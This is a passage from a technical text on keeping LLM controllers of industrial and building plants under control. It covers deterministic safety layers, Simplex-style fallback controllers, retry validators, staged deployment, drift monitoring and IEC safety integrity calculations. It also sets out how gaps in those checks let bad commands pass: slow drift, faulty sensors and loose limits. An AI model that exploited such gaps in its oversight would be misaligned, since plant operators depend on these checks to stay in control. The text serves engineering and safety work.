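The safety layer in *Narrow and Deep*, which refused many of the agents' commands, runs the same checks in the same order every time. It first checks that the agent may change this setpoint and that the new value is within the permitted range. It then checks whether a person has recently written to the plant, since an operator who is already intervening may know something the agent does not. Finally, it checks the command against limits on the size of each step, the change per hour, the total change and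 the waiting time between changes. If the command passes, the layer writes the value to the plant and reads it back.

Let $u$ be the proposed command and $x$ the recorded state of the plant, including recent commands. Each check $c_k$ equals 1 if the command passes and 0 if it fails. The rule is

$$u_{\text{sent}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } c_k(u,x) = 1 \text{ for every check } k \\ u_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

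The formula does not include the model's stated reason, so once the model has proposed 6.7 °C, the wording of that reason cannot affect whether the value passes.

The sample log entry in the previous section recorded a command to lower a chilled-water setpoint from 7.2 to 6.7 °C. The table shows a fuller set of checks on that command. The range comes from the NIST laboratory, and the other limits are invented.

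| Check | Limit | This command | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tag | Setpoint is on the model's list | On the list | Whether it is the right setpoint to change |
| Range | 4.4 to 21.1 °C | 6.7 °C | A poor value inside the range |
| Rate of change | 0.6 °C per command, ten minutes apart | 0.5 °C, after 25 minutes | Many small steps in one direction |
| Cumulative change | 1.5 °C since an operator last typed in a setpoint (8.0 °C) | 1.3 °C in total | Harm from a change within the limit |
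| Interlocks | Chilled water flowing, no maintenance lock | Both satisfied | Hazards that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Freshness of data | Readings at most 30 seconds old | Oldest is 12 seconds old | A reading that is recent but wrong |
| Predicted effect | Cooling load below 25 kW for 30 minutes | Peak of 23.9 kW | Errors in the simulator, and later effects |

The command passes, so the layer sends 6.7 °C. If the model then outputs 6.2 °C, the total change would be 1.8 °C, so the layer rejects the command. The fallback in this example is to hold 6.7 °C and alert the operator.

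The model received its input at 14:10:02, but the command went out at 14:11:49, after the operator had approved it. The readings behind the decision were 107 seconds old by then, so for the freshness check the layer has to read the sensors again before it runs the other checks.

Predictions are more informative when the layer also simulates doing nothing. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, measure how close a variable $s$ comes to an upper limit $L$, relative to its normal value $s_{\text{nom}}$:

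$$m = \frac{L - s}{L - s_{\text{nom}}}$$

The margin $m$ is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. The check refuses a command if the simulation crosses a limit, or if the smallest margin is more than 0.2 lower than it would be with no action. Suppose the normal cooling load is 15 kW. Without the command, the setpoint would stay at 7.2 °C and the load would peak at 22 kW, giving a smallest margin of 0.30. With the command, the smallest margin would be 0.11. The drop of 0.19 is less than 0.2, so the command passes.

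The read-back happens after the command is sent, so it cannot prevent a bad command. It shows that the control system now holds a setpoint of 6.7 °C, but only a temperature sensor can confirm that the chiller has brought the water to that temperature.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Holding the last setpoint is a poor fallback if that setpoint is causing the problem. The Simplex architecture, which predates LLM controllers, uses a second controller as the fallback. It pairs a complex controller that may perform better but that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that they have verified. A decision module chooses which controller runs the plant. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as an architecture for process control in which only the simple controller and the decision module need certification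 in advance. Aircraft use the pattern too. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that takes over and performs a fixed roll and pull to avoid hitting the ground.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still succeed. One test, described in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), asks what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the simple controller took over after that. If $f(x,u)$ is the predicted state after that interval, and $R$ is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the plant safe, the complex controller may continue only if

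$$f(x,u) \in R$$

and the plant also stays safe during the interval itself.

Suppose a tank overflows at 100 cm and its level can rise by at most 2 cm a minute. An LLM controller decides every five minutes, and the simple controller needs three minutes to close the inlet valve. The level could rise 10 cm before the next decision and another 6 cm while the valve closes. The LLM may therefore keep control only while the level is at or below 84 cm. If the simple controller took over at 95 cm, the tank could overflow even if it started closing the valve immediately.

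This argument holds for any LLM, however it reasons, but only under certain conditions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* states that the guarantee requires the decision module and the simple controller to run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A level sensor that reads 20 cm too low would defeat the guarantee. Engineers also disagree about how much to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller, so even the backup can be a neural network. A cooling plant seldom needs this, because the conventional rule that the LLM replaced is usually still available and engineers can read it.

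### Designs that let the model try again

A safety layer can also return a refusal to the model as feedback. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a loop in which the model proposes an action, a simulation runs it and a validator compares the outcome with the limits. If the action fails, the next prompt includes what went wrong. When the permitted attempts run out, control passes to a conservative fallback or a person.

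In the first test, models had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation using a list of permitted transitions. If state 1 leads only to state 2, and state 2 only to state 0, then 1–2–0 is valid and 1–0 is not, so the validator can determine exactly whether a route is valid. GPT-4o's first route was valid in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the size of the list, and it found a valid route in every case within five retries. On the largest lists, a small Llama model's first route was valid in 25% of cases, which rose to only 30% after retries because the model kept proposing routes that the validator had already rejected.

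The second test was harder to validate. The model had to hold the average temperature of two small heaters while a fan cooled one of them. On the physical heaters, GPT-3.5's average error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller. In simulation, its error was about three times the PID controller's (0.62 compared with 0.21 degrees), although Vyas and Mercangöz describe the performance as similar. Decisions on the physical heaters took 34 seconds on average, and the temperatures kept changing while the model revised its answer, which led to more retries.

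The heater experiment also lacked the fallback that the design calls for. When the software ran out of attempts, it applied the best action it had found, even if that action had not passed validation. Retries used this way may improve commands on average, but they do not prevent bad commands from reaching the equipment.

The validator has to suit the decision. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares two types. A symbolic validator checks a proposal against the plant's structure, for example whether a valve exists and whether the next operating state is reachable. This takes almost no time, so the model can make many attempts. But it would accept a temperature target that the plant cannot reach because the cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation-based validator would catch that, but it slows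 the decision and allows fewer attempts.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, tests the approach on a simulated batch plant with four tanks. Deterministic software checks each plan against interlocks, operating limits and the simulated outcome before any equipment moves. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs without a retry, and GPT-4o-mini in 51. When the main pump was degraded, GPT-4o-mini often chose the right bypass equipment but also switched on the failing pump. Retries fixed only 44% of the runs that needed correction for this fault. A model can keep repeating a mistake that the validator rejects, so the plant still needs a fallback that can handle the fault.

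Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, build the limits into the connections between controllers. Each control loop has its own LLM agent, which controls one variable, and selectors resolve conflicting requests by taking the higher or lower value. If one agent outputs 40% ventilation to keep a barn warm, another outputs 60% to remove moisture, and moisture has priority, a selector that takes the maximum sends 60%, whatever explanation either agent gives. The paper tests the design in a four-day dairy-barn scenario, with a small model on a consumer graphics card making decisions every five minutes.

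A selector guarantees that conflicts are resolved according to the designer's priorities. It doesn't check whether the requests are correct, so if both agents wrongly request 10%, it sends 10%. Nogueira and Skogestad also tried replacing the fixed selection rules with an LLM. That version would need separate fixed limits to provide the same guarantee.

Schall (2026) derives the checks in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* from piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how a plant's equipment, pipes and instruments connect. The LLM only observes and proposes actions. Separate deterministic software checks that the named item exists, that it can be actuated, and that the action is consistent with the position the item takes when it fails. The software also checks what the action would affect downstream. Each scenario has a list of forbidden actions.

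Schall tested the checks on 43 proposals constructed for the test and on 50 LLM runs. The models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario, and the checks caught every invalid proposal of the kinds they covered. However, an invalid or unsafe proposal can still pass if a drawing is out of date or an unsafe action is missing from the forbidden list, even when the software works as designed.

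### Which checks kept a simulated plant running

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz compared five kinds of check in 20 fault scenarios on a simulated chemical plant. Without an LLM, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table shows the number of stops when an LLM could intervene.

| Check before execution | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command is valid and within range | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
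| The same, plus a second call to the LLM as judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| The same, plus a 30-minute simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| The same, plus rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| The same rules, plus a simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Each figure comes from one run per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The extra checks made little difference for the three larger models. They mattered more in a separate series in which GPT-5 nano could act again every five minutes. In that series, GPT-5 nano stopped the plant nine times with only the basic check, five times with the simulation and eleven times with the LLM judge. The judge assesses a description of the proposal without simulating it, and it may make the same mistakes as the proposer because both are the same model.

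In four scenarios, the plant lost condenser cooling, and no single action the researchers evaluated could keep it within its limits. A controlled shutdown may be the right response in those cases, so counting only the number of stops can make a sensible fallback look like a failure.

### Bad commands that pass

One of the *OperAItor* runs shows that a permitted command can make a fault worse. A drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking, and GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level setpoint. The new value was within range, but the level controller lowered the level by drawing off more liquid, which added to the leak. The independent protective system stopped the plant after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 minutes when no LLM intervened.

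Bad sensors can defeat several checks at once. The broken outdoor sensor from the first section, which read 61 °C, might send a new reading every second and so pass any freshness check. A simulation that started from that reading would also be wrong. Comparing the reading with a second sensor's helps, unless the two share a fault. The *OperAItor* results provide little evidence about this risk, because the simulated protective system always used the plant's true state, even when the ordinary controllers received false readings.

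Limits can be too loose or too strict. In *Narrow and Deep*, the limit on total change was too strict, allowing only about 0.5 °C when the agent had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports a more extreme case. An LLM set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes, and a gate simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine limits. The required purity was 99%, which was also the upper limit, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. This accounted for 534 of the gate's 590 refusals. At one operating point, the gate refused the required purity itself, and all 50 runs ended at the first decision. Rosenthal proposes setting targets slightly inside the limits.

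Slow drift is harder to catch because no single command looks dangerous. When the feed to Rosenthal's column rose by 20%, the model sometimes treated the disturbed composition as its new target, then moved that target a little further at each decision. Early on, every 30-minute simulation stayed within all nine limits. By the time the gate began rejecting commands, its fallback, the last accepted target, had also drifted. The gate cut the worst accumulated error by about 93%, but none of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to the required composition within the hour. A limit on total change from the original target would have stopped the drift earlier. A limit that restarts every hour might not, since a setpoint falling 1.5 °C an hour could go from 6.7 °C to the 4.4 °C minimum in just over 90 minutes.

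Rosenthal's gate and the *OperAItor* simulation both used an exact copy of the simulated plant, which no real plant has. In the worked command, the predicted peak load was 23.9 kW. If the real load were 5% higher, it would reach 25.1 kW and cross the limit. Engineers can allow for this by comparing past predictions with the plant historian and tightening the limit by the usual error, although past errors may not predict those during a new fault. The studies of the column and the chemical plant also had time for decisions that may not be available in a real plant. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant during each decision. GPT-5 nano took about two minutes per decision when it had to wait for simulations.

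### Whether limits make faithful reasons unnecessary

Schall concludes that using LLM advice safely in process plants is fundamentally an architecture problem, solved by deterministic checks and independent layers of protection. This suggests that operators do not need the model's reasons to be faithful. The argument is strong for hazards that engineers can express as a limit on a measured quantity. For example, the 84 cm limit on the tank prevents an overflow whether the model's reason is true, false or missing.

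But fixed limits don't explain why the model gave a bad command, and the next bad command may cause harm while staying within the limits. After the drum emptied early, an engineer would want to know whether GPT-5 nano had missed the leak or misunderstood how the level controller works. The first mistake requires better information in the prompt, and the second may require a different model.

The model's stated reasons helped Rosenthal fix the drifting targets. At one operating point, five of ten runs lowered the purity target as the actual purity fell, and the model described doing this in its reasons. Rosenthal suspected that the prompt was ambiguous because it told the model to minimise the error without making clear that this meant the error from the original specification. Adding one clarifying instruction eliminated the drift there and at another operating point where six of ten runs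 had drifted. This change served as a counterfactual test of the suspected cause and removed the drift, which the gate had only contained.

The same study shows that engineers can diagnose some faults without the model's stated reasons. The gate's log recorded which limit each proposal broke and by how much, which was enough to find the badly placed purity limit. Replays can also expose a cause that the model never mentions. Diagnosis therefore requires evidence about what drove the command, and a faithful reason is one quick way to get it.

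Accountability depends on a decision log, which Vyas and colleagues call "non-negotiable for industrial use" in their tutorial. An investigator can use the log to find that a command passed every check and that someone had set a limit too loosely. If blame depends on why the model chose the command, the investigator also needs to replay the decision.

Requiring a justification may also improve the commands, even if nobody trusts the justification. *OperAItor* requires the model to cite readings from a trusted record and does not accept the model's own diagnosis as evidence. In all four scenarios in which a single pump failed, Llama 3.2 3B started a standby pump within two and a half minutes under these rules, but did nothing with only the basic check. The required form may have guided the model towards a useful action, but the planning method and the feedback may also have differed, so the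 experiment cannot isolate the cause.

Limits also leave the model free to choose among permitted commands. A cooling plant could safely run at either 6.7 or 7.2 °C, and the choice may depend on how the model weighs comfort against energy cost. An owner who wants the cheaper setting whenever the rooms are comfortable enough can write that as a rule and check it. If the owner leaves the trade-off to the model, the safety layer will accept either setpoint, and only replays can show whether comfort or cost decided the choice.

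## How opaque controllers are tested and brought into service

A safety layer limits the harm a bad command can do, but a plant's managers still have to decide whether to let an opaque controller send commands. Because they cannot judge the controller by reading its decision rule, they watch what it does, first on saved data and later on live equipment, and give it more authority as the evidence builds up.

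### The usual stages

The table shows a typical sequence for an LLM controller that sets a building's chilled-water temperature. The reasons to stop are examples, and plants often merge or skip stages.

| Stage | What engineers measure | What would stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Commands the model proposes for saved plant data, including past faults | Commands outside the limits, or conflicting commands for the same input |
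| Simulation | Temperatures, energy use and recovery from simulated faults | Worse control than the existing controller |
| Factory acceptance test, before delivery | Whether the complete system meets its specification, including alarms and logs | A failed handover to the existing controller |
| Site acceptance test, after installation | The same functions with the plant's own sensors and network | Wrong units, swapped sensor names or failed read-backs |
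| Shadow running: live data, but no commands reach the equipment | Response times and differences from the existing controller's commands | Late answers, or large differences that nobody can account for |
| Advice to operators | How often operators reject proposals, and what happens after they accept one | Repeated rejections on safety grounds |
| Limited authority | Control quality, refused commands and operator takeovers | A broken limit, or frequent takeovers |
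| Wider authority | The same measures across seasons, loads and faults | Poor results in conditions that earlier stages did not cover |
| Withdrawal | How smoothly the plant returns to its previous controls | A fallback that no longer works, or operators who are out of practice |

Neither offline replay nor shadow running shows what the new controller's commands would have done to the plant. Until operators start carrying out the controller's advice, engineers can estimate those effects only with a simulator.

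A clean record in shadow running also proves less than it seems to. Suppose an LLM controller makes a decision every 15 minutes for 35 days, and none of its 3,360 commands would have been dangerous. If each command has an independent probability $p$ of being dangerous, the chance of seeing none in $n$ commands is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{3360} \approx 0.09\%$$

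The record is therefore compatible with about 31 dangerous commands a year. The true uncertainty is larger, because decisions made in the same month are similar and a summer month has no frost.

### Google's cooling controllers

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some better practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and the operators asked whether the system could do it without them.

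By August 2018, Google's AI system was controlling several data centres directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded actions with a low confidence estimate and those that would break a constraint, and the local control system checked the chosen action again. Operators could return to the conventional rules at any time. Google also kept the system within narrower limits than it could have, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen them later.

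Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%. The comparison was with the data centres' past performance, so other changes at the sites could have contributed. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, but none of them explains the system's actions. Operators had seen its recommendations for some time before it took control, which may have served some of the purpose of an explanation.

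A later project produced better evidence about savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a similar algorithm at a university and at a building with shops, homes and a clinic. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the algorithm and a rule-based controller from Trane, a building-equipment company. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling load. The algorithm used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

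The building's operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the algorithm's commands. Control went back to the rules automatically if the algorithm broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action.

The constraints also needed testing. There were 59 on the commands and 24 on the plant's readings, and the facility managers had never had to write them down so precisely. Some combinations ruled out every possible action. The researchers also compared the algorithm's choices with those of the rule-based controller, and found cases where that controller took a sensible action that the algorithm's constraints prohibited. Shadow running can expose mistakes in the constraints in the same way, before the new controller has any control over the plant.

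The part of the project most relevant to explanations is how the researchers decided whether a new model was fit to use. Early models predicted energy use accurately on historical data without using the proposed commands. The rule-based controller had rarely varied its settings, so a model could predict well from the state of the plant alone. These models would have passed an ordinary accuracy check, but they were useless for choosing between commands.

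Luo and colleagues therefore tested how predictions changed when they altered one command and held everything else fixed. In one test, they moved a chiller's temperature setpoint up or down by 0.28 °C and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected from engineering knowledge and past data. They combined a few dozen such relationships into one score:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{mean}_r \left[ \frac{\operatorname{mean}_d \left|\Delta^{\text{predicted}}_{d,r} - \Delta^{\text{expected}}_{d,r}\right|}{n_r} \right]$$

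Here $r$ is a relationship, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses at low load, and $d$ is a saved plant state. The scale $n_r$ makes different relationships comparable. A lower score is better, and a model that ignores commands scores badly because it predicts no change. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model, and the researchers sometimes accepted less accurate predictions on historical data to improve it.

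This resembles the counterfactual tests described earlier, but it examines the predictions behind the controller's commands rather than a stated reason. It shows whether the model has learned the physics that its decisions depend on. Engineers could ask an LLM controller the same questions, as Shioda and colleagues did with their simulated building.

### A distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant

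Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, brought a reinforcement-learning controller into service on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant, in Yokkaichi, belonged to the chemical company JSR and passed to ENEOS Materials in April 2022. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators previously adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes because conventional controllers could not hold the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible well enough at the same time.

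In *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), a Japanese government document from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, one plant owner says that without a proper assessment of reliability, they would trust AI only with unimportant equipment, where it might not be worth having. The choice of task avoided this dilemma because the column mattered to production but already had interlocks and other protection that worked independently of the AI.

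The project began in August 2020. Engineers trained the controller on a simulator, then checked it against past and live data from the plant. Yokogawa (2022) lists the questions they asked at this stage:

- On past data, was it stable, and what did it do when problems occurred?
- On live data, was it stable, and was product quality within specification?
- Were veteran operators satisfied with its instructions?

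For about six months, operators reviewed the controller's proposals and, when they accepted one, typed it into the control system. The controller then ran the valves directly for 35 days in January and February 2022, within fixed limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active. During those 35 days, no operator took over and all the product met its specification.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller stayed stable through a seasonal temperature range of about 40 °C and used 40% less steam to hold the liquid level than manual control did. ENEOS Materials says that by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. The evidence comes from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's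 coverage.

Before approving the controller, the engineers sent it back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. They supplied the explanations themselves, using their knowledge of the process. This screened out behaviour that made no physical sense to them, but it did not test whether a plausible explanation was faithful to the controller.

The controller still surprised operators after this screening. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later became comfortable with it. Their confidence seems to have come from months of good results, since the published accounts do not describe the controller giving them any explanation. Yokogawa lists "explainable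 operation" among the algorithm's benefits but does not describe what it involves.

While the controller was still giving advice, the companies formally required its output to stay within a safe range, remain stable and improve energy efficiency, according to a 2021 case summary from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency. The summary lists no requirement for the controller to explain its decisions. Another system in the same collection, which predicts pipe corrosion, must name the variables behind each prediction because a maintenance engineer has to find the cause. A plant can reasonably require explanations for diagnosis while approving a controller mainly on its behaviour.

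Yokogawa also assessed the model with reference to the government guidelines, an executive told Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023). The assessment was not fully independent, because Yokogawa and the plant's owner carried it out themselves and managers from both companies had sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines.

### How far LLM controllers have come

LLM control is at a much earlier stage. Of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, four were pilots in real buildings, and two of those reported the same deployment. The reviewers rated three studies as near-term, 63 as research-only and none as ready now. Of the 15 studies of control and optimisation, 12 used only simulation. One study of a hospital's chiller plant was presented as a field study, but its methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the plant.

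A "ready now" rating required sustained or repeated use in normal operation, under human oversight and without autonomous authority over safety-critical actions. "Near-term" meant that a study had shown the intended role to be feasible but more work was needed, such as more field tests or lower latency. One reviewer assigned all the ratings. The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English indexed by the end of March 2026, so it leaves out suppliers' documents and preprints and may miss failed deployments.

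Neubauer and colleagues also distinguish four levels of responsibility:

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LLM advises, human decides | An operator makes and carries out the decision | The LLM suggests a setpoint |
| LLM generates, human reviews | An engineer checks the LLM's work before anyone uses it | The LLM writes control code |
| LLM autonomous, low risk | The LLM sends commands where mistakes cost little | The LLM changes a comfort setpoint |
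| LLM autonomous, high risk | The LLM sends safety-relevant commands without human oversight | The LLM starts equipment or shuts down a boiler |

Of the 66 studies, four gave an LLM autonomous control at low risk and none did so at high risk. The same installation can fall into different risk levels depending on the command. An LLM that adjusts a room's temperature by half a degree has low-risk authority, but one that also decides when chillers start is high-risk under the review's definition.

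Once an LLM acts alone, nobody reads its stated reason for a command before the command takes effect, so the reason can help only with later diagnosis.

The strongest field evidence comes from an office pilot called Office-in-the-Loop, which ran for about seven and a half weeks over two periods. Sawada and colleagues gave an LLM sensor data, occupants' comments and thermal images of the office, and it produced heating and cooling setpoints. Energy use fell by 47.9% when the LLM worked alone. *ThermoLLM* adds that dissatisfaction with comfort fell by 26.3%, and that the thermal images did not significantly improve the balance between energy and comfort.

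These improvements are large, but they come from one office over less than two months. *ThermoLLM* also criticises earlier studies of LLM control, including this one, for not showing whether results stay consistent across runs, scenarios and models. Nobody can rerun the same weeks in a real office, but researchers could replay the saved inputs and measure how much the setpoints vary.

The review describes the pilot deployment both as closed-loop and as having a human in the loop, so it is also unclear how much authority the model had. Occupants' feedback served as a safeguard, but giving feedback is different from approving each setpoint. A building owner who wanted to repeat the result would need to know which arrangement was used.

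Industrial examples from 2026 show a similar gap between advising and controlling. GE Vernova's assistant is in use at two gas power plants, but it only retrieves and explains control logic and cannot send commands. LLM agents changed setpoints at the Korean test plant, but only in 14 research runs, and they could change only one setpoint in each. The Yokkaichi controller runs equipment around the clock, but it is a reinforcement-learning controller trained for a single column, so its record is weak evidence of how an LLM would perform there.

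Neubauer and colleagues ask that any near-term use of LLMs in buildings have, at a minimum, trusted source documents, human review of safety-related outputs, fixed limits outside the model, a fallback, full logs and tests on real building data. They do not include faithful explanations in this minimum, but they do ask for explanations to be checked when an LLM explains another controller's decisions, since the explanation is then the LLM's main output.

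### Changing a model, a prompt or a document

Process plants use a procedure called management of change, in which engineers assess and approve changes before anyone makes them. For an LLM controller, this procedure has to cover more than the model, because a reworded prompt, a revised operating manual or new software for summarising the plant's history can also change the controller's commands.

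In the Google project, Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on the latest data, so the controller changed slightly from day to day. In the Yokogawa project at Yokkaichi, staff instead kept using one version while engineers developed the next, and they could go back to the earlier version if the new one performed poorly.

Yokogawa's published accounts are inconsistent. In its 2023 announcement, the company said that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and presented this as evidence of robustness. But in a later account, it said that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns or different changes. A log with version numbers would settle this, and an engineer would need to know before assuming that the old model had worked on the modified plant.

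Neubauer and colleagues warn that hosted LLMs make version control harder because providers can update them without telling customers. A plant can keep the exact file it tested if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers. If it uses a hosted service, it can request a dated version and advance notice of changes, and run a fixed set of inputs every day to check for unannounced changes.

Engineers should also test each new revision of a document before the live controller can retrieve it. If the controller relies on a retrieved cooling procedure and someone uploads a new revision, the next command may differ even though the model and prompt have not changed.

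As with the replays described earlier, engineers need to run each test case many times. If a new version gives a dangerous command in 5% of runs on a particular input, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time. Twenty runs have a 64% chance of revealing it ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs.

A practical retest might use 200 saved inputs, chosen to include sensor faults and extreme weather, with 20 runs of each. At two seconds per decision, this takes a little over two hours. Suppose the old version lowered the setpoint in 18 of 20 runs on one input, and the new version does so in 12. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 55. But about ten of the 200 inputs would show a difference this clear by chance even if nothing had changed, so the engineers should rerun the flagged inputs many more times before concluding that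 the new version behaves differently.

A larger change can send the controller further back in the sequence of stages. Even a corrected spelling in the prompt can shift an LLM's output, but engineers might need to rerun only the saved inputs. A new model should go back through simulation and shadow running, and engineers should repeat any tests of the controller's stated reasons.

### Monitoring for drift and withdrawing a controller

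A controller can also become unsuitable because the plant changes. During Luo and colleagues' experiments, temperature sensor readings drifted, then jumped when technicians recalibrated the sensors. Chillers lose efficiency over months as dirt and scale build up, then recover at once after cleaning.

In one case, the sensors inside the chillers read about 1.1 °C higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 7.2 °C. The algorithm learned to set the chillers to 8.3 °C, which kept the supply water exactly at the 7.2 °C limit. If a technician then corrected the chillers' sensors, the same setting would make the supply water 1.1 °C too warm until the algorithm adapted. A controller may therefore need retesting after routine maintenance, even if nobody has changed its software.

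Engineers can look for drift by tracking how often the safety layer blocks commands, how often operators reject proposals and how large the controller's forecast errors are. A rise in any of these is a reason to reduce the controller's authority while someone investigates. Engineers can also check whether the plant has moved outside the tested conditions. In another of the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's cases, an AI system for running a plant must signal when it enters an "unknown field", a state outside its training data. An LLM has no such clear boundary, but separate software can compare current readings with the range covered in testing.

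An AI controller is easiest to withdraw when the old controls still work and people still know how to use them. Staff at Yokkaichi say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation at any time. For this column, normal operation meant adjusting two valves by hand every 15 minutes, day and night. After four years of automatic control, a plant in that position needs to schedule practice runs without the AI, because otherwise few people on shift may have ever done the job.

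## Standards, safety cases and legal duties

The operators at Yokkaichi came to trust their controller after months of good results, but no trial is long enough to reveal accidents expected only once in thousands of years. Hazardous plants deal with such rare accidents through functional safety, the engineering of equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61511, available in full as IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries.

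### Hazards, protection layers and integrity levels

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which a team goes through the plant one item at a time and asks what would happen if, say, a valve stuck or a level sensor read too low. For each dangerous event, the team estimates how often it would begin and how much harm it could do. They then add protection layers, such as a relief valve, a containment wall or an automatic shutdown, until the expected frequency of harm is tolerable.

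A valve can stick open or closed, and engineers have failure data for both, but an LLM controller has no such short list of failures. The cautious assumption is that it may output any command the software lets through, at the worst possible moment, and keep repeating it. Engineers then don't have to predict the model's reasoning.

A protection layer counts fully only if it is independent, meaning it still works after the fault that started the event and after other layers have failed. A shutdown function that uses the same level sensor as the controller is not independent, because one bad reading could both cause an overflow and keep the shutdown from triggering.

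Engineers specify how reliable a shutdown function must be with a safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508 has one scale for functions that the plant needs at most once a year and another for functions that it needs more often:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent demands) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
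| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

A SIL 1 function cuts the frequency of an accident by a factor of 10 to 100. Under IEC 61511, engineers should avoid relying on SIL 4 functions where they reasonably can.

For each safety integrity level, the standards require software to be developed by stricter methods, as well as setting a target failure rate. Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail because it wears out at random, but a software fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions return. Engineers therefore specify what the software must do, then check the code against that specification. Nobody wrote an LLM's decision rule, so they cannot check it in this way, and passing many tests would not by itself qualify the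 model for a level.

### The calculation for one tank

The previous example of a tank that overflows at 100 cm can show what this means for an LLM controller. Suppose the tank holds a flammable solvent and its owner tolerates one serious accident in 50,000 years. A containment wall holds nine spills out of ten. If $f_0$ is how often the controller loses control of the level, and each $P$ is the chance that a layer fails when needed, the accident frequency is

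$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_0 \times P_{\text{wall}} \times P_{\text{shutdown}}$$

A conventional controller might lose control once in ten years. Engineers cannot simply claim a much better figure. Under the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, they may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than $10^{-5}$ times an hour, or about once in 11 years, unless it meets the standard's requirements for safety systems. The shutdown function then needs

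$$P_{\text{shutdown}} = \frac{0.00002}{0.1 \times 0.1} = 0.002$$

It may fail once in 500 demands, which is SIL 2.

A supplier might offer an LLM that watches the level and closes the inlet if the conventional controller fails. If the LLM worked nine times out of ten, the plant could buy a less reliable shutdown function. The LLM could instead replace the conventional controller.

| Role of the LLM | Assumption | Permitted failures of the shutdown function | Level |
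|---|---|---|---|
| Extra protection layer | Stops nine upsets in ten | 1 in 50 demands | SIL 1 |
| Extra protection layer | No credit | 1 in 500 demands | SIL 2 |
| Controls the tank | Loses control once a year | 1 in 5,000 demands | SIL 3 |

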